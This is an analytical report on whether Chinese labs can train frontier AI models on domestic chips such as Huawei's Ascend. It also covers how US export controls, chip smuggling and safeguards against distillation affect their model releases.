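Chinese chips alone are probably enough to train frontier models, at least ones somewhat behind the best American models. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and said it had trained the model from start to finish on Chinese chips. The evidence for Z.ai is much weaker. Journalists reported that it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Z.ai's technical documents don't confirm this, and some details in them point to Nvidia hardware.

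A company that says it trained a model on Chinese chips may mean only part of the training. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, when a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of data, from post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. Pre-training takes the most compute. A lab could pre-train a model on Nvidia chips, post-train it on Ascends, and still advertise it as trained on Chinese hardware.

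### Why training is harder than inference

Chips that serve users can work in small groups, and if one group fails, the operator sends its requests to another. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on the model of that name, describes a system like this for post-training. The servers that generate practice answers regularly signal that they are working, and the system removes any that look unhealthy and sends their requests elsewhere.

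Slow or faulty hardware disrupts pre-training much more, because all the chips work on one model and must combine their corrections at every step. One slow chip or cable therefore delays thousands of other chips. If a chip fails, engineers usually have to reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since.

These interruptions become more frequent as the cluster grows. Suppose that each chip, with its share of cables and servers, fails once in five years, and that each restart takes ten minutes. A cluster of 10,000 chips would fail every 4.4 hours and lose about 4 percent of its time. With 100,000 chips, it would fail every 26 minutes and lose more than a quarter. Engineers can reduce the loss with spare machines and faster restarts, but they have to build and test those systems first.

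Small numerical differences also matter more in training, because each step builds on the last. During reinforcement learning for GLM-5, Z.ai's engineers found that some fast routines for selecting the relevant parts of a text gave slightly inconsistent results. The model's performance dropped sharply after a few steps. They switched to a slower routine that always gave the same result for the same input. A lab that moves to a new type of chip has to check for problems like this again.

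### Software and utilisation

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual way to calculate utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text), two to make a prediction and four to calculate corrections. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Engineers multiply the operations per token by the tokens processed per second, then divide by the chips' rated speed.

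The guide recommends aiming for more than 40 percent, but that is hard to reach on large clusters. Exchanging data takes 10 to 15 percent of the time even with 64 chips, and splitting a model into four consecutive stages leaves chips idle for another 15 to 25 percent. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning a job to machines at random can make it two to three times slower.

Software determines how much of this loss engineers can avoid. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, and researchers have spent well over a decade writing and debugging tools for it. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and the company also offers MindSpore as an alternative to PyTorch, the framework most labs use to build and train models. Both Huawei tools are newer and have fewer users, so a lab using them is more likely to run into a problem that nobody has solved yet.

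The hardware also favors certain models. Ascend chips have one kind of unit for multiplying large tables of numbers and another, relatively weak kind for smaller calculations. To run GLM-5 on Ascends, Z.ai's engineers merged 13 small operations into one so that both kinds of unit could work at the same time. That work was only for inference, and training would also need efficient code for calculating the corrections to the model's weights.

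Huawei has shown that good software can get respectable results from its Ascend chips. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), its researchers reported 30 percent utilisation when training a model on about 6,000 of them. They considered the model comparable to DeepSeek's R1. Huawei knows its own chips better than any customer does, so other labs may do worse. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a study of training software developed with AI, set utilisation targets of 13 and then 25 percent on the Ascend 910. Its test model had only 130 million parameters, and every chip could hold a full copy, which avoids the most demanding communication between chips.

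Nvidia users don't always achieve higher utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for pre-training on Nvidia's B300, or 18 percent after counting the slow periods that followed restarts. But the B300 is rated at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 780 trillion for the Ascend 910C. At 18 percent utilisation, a B300 does about 405 trillion useful operations per second, while a 910C at 30 percent does about 234 trillion. The B300 is therefore about 1.7 times as fast in this example, compared with 2.9 times by rated speed. The models and clusters differ too much for a fair comparison of the chips, but the example shows why both rated speed and utilisation need to be considered.

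### How much training can a cluster do?

The compute that goes into a model depends on four things:

useful compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Take two clusters of 910Cs that each train for 90 days using 16-bit numbers. Assume that the smaller one matches Huawei's 30 percent and that the larger one reaches only 20 percent because of extra waiting and failures:

| Cluster | Utilisation | Useful operations in 90 days |
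|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 30% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 chips | 20% | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The larger cluster has ten times as many chips as the smaller one but does less than seven times as much work. If its utilisation fell to 10 percent, it would do only about three times as much.

Even the smaller cluster is big enough to train a model like GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or about 6.8 × 10^24 in total, which 10,000 chips could do in 34 days. Those chips would draw only about 15 megawatts, so Z.ai doesn't need a gigawatt to train another GLM-5. It would need far more power to train a much larger model, run many experiments at once or serve many users.

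### What does linking more chips cost?

Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins more chips with fast links than a standard Nvidia rack does. This is especially useful for models like GLM-5, which consist of many "experts", groups of parameters that specialise during training. The model sends each token to a few experts, which often sit on different chips, so data has to move between them. Z.ai reduced the number of layers in GLM-5 to limit this traffic, and CloudMatrix can keep more of it on fast links.

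CloudMatrix already uses more than twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's comparable rack, and its successor will probably do worse. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the new Ascend 950DT, a system with 8,192 of these chips would have the rated compute of about 4,100 H100s and need about 15 megawatts. Current Nvidia systems could provide the same compute with about 3.4 megawatts.

Chinese labs can afford the electricity to run more chips, but the added failures and time chips spend waiting are harder to deal with. Matching 10,000 B300s at 18 percent utilisation would take about 17,000 910Cs at 30 percent, but almost 35,000 if the 910Cs' utilisation fell to 15 percent.

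### Did Z.ai train GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips?

The claim spread when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reported that the company had "purportedly" trained the model entirely on Ascend chips. According to the article, Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Ascend 910Bs with MindSpore and no Nvidia chips, but the article doesn't cite a Z.ai document that says so.

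Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 doesn't show that the model was trained on Chinese chips alone, because the sections on training don't specify which chips Z.ai used. A separate section describes how Z.ai adapted the finished model to seven Chinese chip platforms, with a Huawei server as the main example. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, doesn't specify the training hardware either.

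Some details in the *GLM-5* report suggest that Z.ai used Nvidia chips. Its engineers tested CUDA routines during post-training, and CUDA code doesn't run on Ascends. They chose a PyTorch function instead, which is hard to reconcile with a model trained in MindSpore. They also generated practice answers with 8-bit floating-point numbers to save time. Alderson points out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that the Ascends of that period didn't support this format natively. When Z.ai's engineers adapted GLM-5 to Ascend, they used integers instead.

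The engineers changed part of a design borrowed from DeepSeek because it suited Nvidia's H800 but not other hardware. This is little evidence of which chips they trained the model on, because they write that the change reduces the computation needed to run the finished model and leaves the computation needed to train it the same.

This evidence is not conclusive. It mostly concerns post-training, and Z.ai could have pre-trained the model on other chips. Some Chinese chip designers also offer tools that convert CUDA code for their own processors. But Z.ai more likely than not used Nvidia chips for at least some of GLM-5's training.

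Even if Z.ai did all the new training for GLM-5.2 on Ascends, most of the compute behind the model probably came from the earlier GLM-5 run. The two models have the same number of parameters, and Z.ai's launch post, *GLM-5.2* (2026), describes a design change that the engineers introduced only in mid-training, the stage in which a model learns to handle longer texts. So Z.ai probably started from the GLM-5 it had already pre-trained. About 95 percent of GLM-5's training text came before mid-training. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists GLM-5.2's training data and methods as undisclosed.

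The figure of 100,000 chips is also a little strange. If a 910B, which has one die, is about half as fast as a two-die 910C, then 100,000 of them could pre-train GLM-5 in about ten days at 20 percent utilisation. Z.ai could have rented that many, but the number is equal to a third of the 910Bs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei built in late 2024 and 2025.

Z.ai announced in January that it had trained GLM-Image, a smaller model, entirely on Ascends, so it does advertise such training when it can. One of two forum users, cherryteastain and erwald, pointed this out in an argument about GLM-5. The claim that GLM-5 was also trained on Chinese chips may have started with a news report that Z.ai had developed it "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". One of the users took this to mean that Z.ai had also trained the model on chips designed for inference. The other thought it referred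 only to running the model, which is the more natural reading.

Z.ai also emphasised inference in its notice for GLM-5.2. In the version published by GMT8 Press, the company said the model's online service relied on several domestic platforms and that it was compatible with eight of them, including Ascend.

The claim about GLM-5.2 is therefore unproven, and probably wrong if it refers to pre-training. Tom's Hardware relied on GLM-5.2 to infer that Huawei was the main supplier for the gigawatt site, so the case for that is weaker too.

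### Why did Z.ai buy XCore Sigma?

XCore Sigma's software helps run models on chips from different makers, which Zhitong Finance's *Changes in Hong Kong stocks* calls "heterogeneous" computing. Z.ai needs this because it supported seven Chinese platforms with GLM-5 and eight with GLM-5.2, and each platform needs its own optimised code. When Z.ai changes a model's design, its engineers may have to rewrite parts of that code for every chip.

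The Asia Society's report from Shanghai described this adaptation work, which takes people away from improving the models. Chip counts don't capture this effect of the export controls. Z.ai gained specialists in this work by buying XCore Sigma, and better software would also let it buy whichever chips are available.

The purchase probably helps more with inference than with training. An operator can send some requests to Huawei chips and others to Hygon chips, and users won't notice. In a single training run that used both, the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones, and small differences in how the two round numbers could cause problems. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), Z.ai said in August that its domestic cluster served GLM-5.3-Flash at a cost per token comparable to mainstream Nvidia chips. Z.ai has published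 no similar claim about training a large language model.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is also working on this problem. Its free software, FlagOS, supports 35 AI chips and can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in reporting good news about Chinese chips. If tools like this work as well as their developers say, Chinese engineers will spend less time adapting models to chips.

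### What happened at DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a lab that tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips and gave up. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use them after the success of its R1 model. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems while training R1's successor and could not complete a successful training run, even with help from a team of Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends for inference. The report relied on unnamed sources, though it fits the CSIS finding that DeepSeek had tested the Ascend 910C and found it unattractive for training.

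That was more than a year ago, and later attempts have gone better, though mostly with post-training. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei claims that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips post-trained DeepSeek's V4 model, adjusting all of its parameters. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute similarly post-trained the smaller V4-Flash on 128 910Cs. Both efforts started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained.

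Post-training is a natural place to start using Chinese chips because much of it is inference. The model generates many practice answers, which are then scored and used to update its parameters. Z.ai's system for GLM-5 generates the answers on one set of chips and updates the parameters on another. A lab with a similar system could, in principle, generate answers on Ascend chips and keep its scarcer Nvidia chips for the updates.

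DeepSeek still seems to prefer using Ascends for inference rather than training. It has no current plans to train on the 160,000 chips it wants to install in Inner Mongolia. It may still find them unsuitable for training, or it may just need them more urgently to serve its users.

### Is Meituan's model the proof?

On 17 June, Shen wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Less than two weeks later, Meituan released LongCat-2.0. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model so far trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

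Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 "from scratch" on 50,000 domestic chips, according to a company statement quoted in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan's model page, *LongCat-2.0*, says the full training run used "AI ASIC superpods", large linked systems of specialised AI chips, but doesn't give the number of chips or the country they came from. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that Meituan didn't name the manufacturer. The word "superpods" hints at Huawei but doesn't confirm it.

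Meituan says that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", covered more than 35 trillion tokens and never had to go back to an earlier version of the model because training had become unstable. This would be impressive, since instability can ruin a large run, though some chips may still have failed along the way.

These figures also allow a rough check on efficiency:

1. The model has about 48 billion active parameters, so 35 trillion tokens required about 10^25 operations.
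2. "Millions" means at least 2 million accelerator-days, or 40 days on 50,000 chips.
3. Dividing the operations by that time gives at most about 58 trillion useful operations per second on each chip.

If the chips were 910Cs, their utilisation was no more than about 7.5 percent. For chips half as fast, such as the 910B, it would be about 15 percent. The calculation leaves out some of the work on long texts, and Meituan may have counted failed or idle time, or counted each die of a 910C as a separate accelerator. Even so, Meituan seems to have got much less out of each chip than Huawei did on 6,000, and made up for it by using more chips.

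The result can fairly be described as near the frontier in mid-2026, though it is not the best model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Meituan reports a score of 59.5, slightly above GPT-5.5's 58.6 but well below the 69.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9, compared with 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meituan ran many of the tests itself, and it did not include Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, which had come out on 10 June, in its comparison.

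No outsider has confirmed which chips Meituan used, but other companies have since described similar runs, which makes its claim more believable. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and MindSpore for Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model, from pre-training to inference. In November the company livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards in its training system for three days. Its engineers and Huawei's changed the model's design to suit the chips, which raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent. ByteDance says it has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips too, as practice for larger runs.

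### What would a model from the gigawatt site add?

The evidence gets weaker as the number of chips increases:

| Model | Chips | Work done on them | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 128 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training | Technical report by outside researchers |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascends | Full training | Huawei's technical report, with utilisation |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Full training | Media reports and a livestream by China Telecom |
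| LongCat-2.0 | About 50,000, maker unnamed | Full training | Meituan's statements |
| GLM-5 family | About 100,000 Ascend 910Bs | Supposedly full training | Press report, not supported by Z.ai's technical documents |

A gigawatt of IT power would run about 665,000 910Cs. At 20 percent utilisation, they could do about 8 × 10^26 useful operations in 90 days, roughly 80 times as many as LongCat-2.0's pre-training took. Using them all in a single training run would require keeping 13 times as many Chinese chips working together as Meituan says it used for LongCat-2.0. Z.ai would probably train one model on only some of the chips and use the rest for experiments and inference.

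A tenth of the site would have about 66,000 chips, slightly more than Meituan's cluster. At 20 percent utilisation, those chips could do about eight times as much computation in 90 days as was used to train LongCat-2.0, or three times as much at 7.5 percent. A model trained there would show that a second company can manage a run of this size. It would also be the first good evidence that Z.ai can pre-train a large language model without Nvidia chips.

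GLM-5.5 is the obvious test case for training a frontier model on Chinese chips alone, unless it is delayed until 2027. To settle the question, Z.ai would have to disclose which chips it used for pre-training, how many it used, how long the run took and how many tokens it covered. Anyone could then calculate the utilisation and see whether Chinese chips remain efficient in such large numbers. Benchmark scores wouldn't be enough, because a lab can improve a model with better data or methods and no additional compute.

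## How far do Chinese labs still depend on American chips?

Chinese labs still depend heavily on American chips, especially to train their largest models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted their main legal route to those chips, renting them in data centers outside China. A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two leading labs faced delays to their next models. This is rough evidence that US sanctions still matter, but American AI companies were also making their models harder to copy, so the rule may explain only part of the delays.

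### The routes to Nvidia chips

Chinese labs have used Nvidia chips that smugglers brought into China, chips they rented abroad, and chips that Chinese companies bought legally before the rules tightened.

Smuggling may be the largest of these. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming that figure refers to IT power, the chips would provide about 1.8 million H100e if they were all Blackwells, or about 1.2 million if they were all H100s. ChinaTalk counted 904,000 H100e from all Chinese designers. Some of its counts are more than a year old, so the difference is probably smaller now, but smuggled chips could still provide more compute than all of China's own chips.

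The public evidence for smuggling comes from trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Part of the gap could be innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears as trade between the two only in China's figures. Ordinary servers are also legal to sell. The prices are harder to explain, because Nanos and colleagues calculate an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for the Malaysian and Indonesian trade, which is what AI servers cost, and the average jumped in 2026.

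They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt includes the building, so $11 billion would equip about 220 megawatts or somewhat more. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore have arrived in earlier years or by routes these statistics don't cover. SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but shares the details only with subscribers.

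It is also unclear how much smuggling has slowed. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the US cracked down on smuggling about a year ago and that renting then became more popular. But *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (ETO, 2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, cites a June report by the Chinese outlet Leiphone that big technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300 directly instead of through intermediaries. These reported purchases and the jump in prices suggest that the crackdown made smuggling harder but did not stop it.

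Estimates of rented capacity are rougher. Everlyn and colleagues wrote that China's largest cloud and internet companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western providers. If 200,000 of those were Blackwells, they would provide about 500,000 H100e, as much as a gigawatt of Huawei's 910Cs. Capacity rented from Asian providers would add to that. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that ending remote access, smuggling and H200 sales would double the US lead in available compute in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. This implies that these routes would otherwise supply about half of the compute Chinese firms can use.

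The older legal stock consists mainly of A800s, H800s and H20s. Between the first two rounds of controls, Nvidia's sales to China totaled $9 billion, enough for 300,000 H800s at an assumed $30,000 each. The real number was lower because some of the money went on weaker chips. Labs can keep these chips under new US rules but can't easily replace them. Parekh, citing the New York Times, writes that Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China.

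### The Megaspeed affair

Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS had concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export regulations. It reached this conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian company could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese lab, as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia.

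Megaspeed, a Singapore company, made this practice a political problem. Investigators had been looking into whether it supplied American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months.

Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Hours after his return, on 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other entities on the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users (ChinaTechNews, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Investigations in the United States and Singapore were still open the next day (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*,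 2026).

By then BIS had already restricted remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains when the rule was issued better than what it contains. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* indicates that officials had been expected to act for some time, and a rule that amends ten parts of the export regulations is hard to write in a week. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

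### What the November rule requires

BIS set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", meaning that it applies while the public can still comment, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese, as they do in the October 2023 chip rule. The same restriction applies to compute for companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

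Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it uses:

1. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.
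2. 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) rounds this to 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That is very little for a frontier lab. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would take about nine months to pre-train GLM-5. A lab can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run across several small sites, because the rule applies to the combined compute of data centers that are networked to work as one. It could still rent enough compute below the threshold to run small experiments or serve a modest number of users.

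The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not automatically end Chinese access. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

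A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the shipment. The remote-access restriction also applies outside these five countries, for example to a data center in Europe that serves a Chinese lab, though press accounts sometimes merge the two parts and describe it as limited to the five.

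Suppliers reacted before BIS could decide many applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators that rent to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and lenders have frozen financing for such projects.

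According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Foreign companies can also keep running Chinese models for their own customers. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) count at least 16 providers outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Chinese labs can therefore reach users abroad without their own chips, but much of that reach depends on American hardware.

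### Which models are late?

Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month, but two people said it had fallen behind (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). One of them said the new rule could push the release to early 2027 or later. KIberblick reports that Z.ai was now aiming for the end of the year, and 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) also gave December as the expected date.

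Moonshot is more exposed because it rents chips abroad to train its models. The forecast that its major releases could come half as often assumes that it loses all of that access, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. One source told Reuters that capacity in China could not fill the shortfall. Feldgoise and colleagues also say that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies. Huawei has sold out of its 910C and shelved its export plans, which also suggests a shortage.

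The rule can't be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its November release date. It took effect on November 19, and data centers already serving Chinese labs could continue doing so until February. A model planned for release in November should have finished pre-training well before then. The rule is a more plausible reason for further delay, since the lab may need more chips than it has under contract, or may lose access to those in February.

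The forecast for Moonshot also depends on something that hasn't happened yet, since BIS could grant licences and Moonshot could find other suppliers. Parekh writes that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centers outside China, and that these were vital for training Kimi K3 this summer. If development time rose in proportion to lost compute, losing nearly all those chips would much more than double the wait, so the source probably assumed that Moonshot would replace many of them.

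Companies' actions are better evidence than insiders' predictions. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data center, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At Huang's price, $150 million would pay for about 3 megawatts of Nvidia systems, or 3,600 H100e, nearly five times the new threshold, though this is only a rough guide because Moonshot would have been renting the chips. Moonshot has also tried harder to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. A lab with enough domestic chips would have little reason to look for Nvidia's in Europe, where its suppliers would also need a licence.

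Z.ai did release another model, GLM-5.4, in the week of the Reuters report. It has about 750 billion parameters, a quarter as many as GLM-5.5. 快科技 said it filled a gap in Z.ai's range and was clearly better than its predecessor but not as good as the best American models. The release is good evidence that the rule has not stopped Z.ai's work. It is weaker evidence about whether Z.ai can train much larger models, since 10,000 Huawei chips could in principle train a model like GLM-5 in about a month.

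All the claims about delays come from unnamed insiders, who may have reasons to exaggerate. Blaming Washington is easier than admitting technical problems, and a company that wants the rule softened might overstate the damage. But a lab that needs investors has good reason to hide a shortage. In September, Z.ai told its investors that computing power was no longer the main short-term limit on its revenue growth. That could be true if the company had enough chips to serve customers, even if it lacked chips for training.

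### Is distillation a better explanation?

One of Reuters' sources partly blamed the GLM-5.5 delay on American labs' new safeguards against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. This lets a lab copy some of the stronger model's skills without repeating all the experiments and training that produced them. If the safeguards caused the delay, it is evidence of dependence on American models, but not necessarily on American chips.

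Chinese labs seem to have used distillation on a large scale. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, including more than 23 million linked to Moonshot. Chinese researchers, cited second-hand by Parekh, say the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models mark their text with a kind of statistical fingerprint and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

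The timing fits this explanation better than it fits the chip rule. American labs tightened their safeguards in September, early enough to disrupt a November release. In October, before the rule came out, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that ending distillation completely could leave Chinese models nine months behind the best American ones, up from three to six.

Distillation doesn't explain everything. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, two months before the crackdown. A company normally turns away paying customers only when it lacks the capacity to serve them, and better training data wouldn't have fixed that. So Moonshot was probably short of chips even while it could still rent them abroad. This doesn't prove that it needed American chips, but few Chinese ones were available.

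The two explanations also overlap. A lab that can no longer copy answers from a stronger model has to generate and test more of its own, which takes more chips. The safeguards against copying would then make the chip rule restrict labs more, and a lab with plenty of compute would be less affected by either.

Z.ai should have been one of the labs least affected by the rule. It has its own clusters, serves one model on 100,000 domestic chips and, according to Bloomberg's source, has a gigawatt site. If GLM-5.5 has four times as many active parameters as GLM-5 and Z.ai trains it on the same amount of text, training would take about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. 100,000 910Cs could do that in about three weeks at 20 percent utilisation, or eight weeks at the 7.5 percent that Meituan may have achieved.

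If Reuters' source is right that losing chips abroad could delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai's gigawatt site had not replaced Nvidia's chips by late November. The site's domestic chips may be busy serving customers or hard to use for training, or Z.ai may need most of its compute for experiments before the final run.

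## Did the export controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The export controls very probably made demand for Chinese AI chips grow faster. They are less likely to have made China better at producing the chips, because the same policy also deprives Chinese factories of machines and memory. People who argue that the controls backfired mostly point to demand, and Z.ai's data center is also evidence of demand.

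### The case that the controls backfired

Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips they restrict. In May 2025 he called the controls a "failure" and urged the White House to lower the barriers before American companies lost the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of that market before the controls (quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). By May 2026 he was telling CNBC that Nvidia had mostly given up the market to Huawei. He said in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence".

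Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* explains how this could happen. If Chinese companies could buy whatever they liked, many would choose Nvidia, whose chips use less electricity and have better software. A Chinese system half as efficient would struggle to win customers. But a company that can't rely on getting Nvidia's chips will buy the Chinese system anyway, as long as it is usable. Its engineers then have to learn Huawei's software, and Huawei learns what to fix in the next generation from the faults they find.

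Z.ai's engineers rewrote parts of GLM-5's code for Ascend chips and adapted the model to six other Chinese platforms. The company then bought XCore Sigma to get better at this kind of work. It would have had little reason to do most of this if it had had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

Changes in US policy gave Chinese buyers another reason to switch to domestic chips. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and cleared the stronger H200 in December. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal that the United States could cut off their supply at any time. 快科技 reports that Chinese customers, who used to look for the strongest chip, now look for the most reliable supply.

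On this view, the United States loses sales and influence. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge after Washington blocked the H20, and Huang said that missing a Chinese market worth perhaps $50 billion would be a "tremendous loss". eWeek's *Jensen Huang* adds that every customer who moves to Huawei's software makes Nvidia's return less certain. Huang told investors in May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to GamesBeat.

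He was still making the argument to House investigators on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him as saying "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G" and reports his warning that the restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market where it could expand production and set technical standards.

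The argument requires only that Huawei is improving faster than it would have without the controls, even if its chips aren't as good as Nvidia's. Liao accepts that the controls raise China's costs and make it harder to train frontier models.

### The reply from McGuire and Feith

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, disputed the argument that the controls backfired. He pointed out that China came to lead or dominate in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without facing comparable US controls. Beijing's wish for self-reliance is much older than the chip rules, so lifting them wouldn't end it. Feith (2026) wrote in *AI and the American Dream*, "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it." He expects Chinese companies to use American chips to train better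 models, build stronger cloud services and sell both abroad, while Beijing continues to replace those chips with Chinese ones.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations disputes that Huawei is catching up. In December 2025 he estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the computing power it produced each year would fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 percent to 2 percent.

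McGuire meant these production figures to be generous, but the first was about right. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice McGuire's central case. Its estimate for 2026, 1.5 million, is between his central and high cases and gives Huawei just under 4 percent of Nvidia's compute. Feith cites a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Epoch's figure is equivalent to about 350,000.

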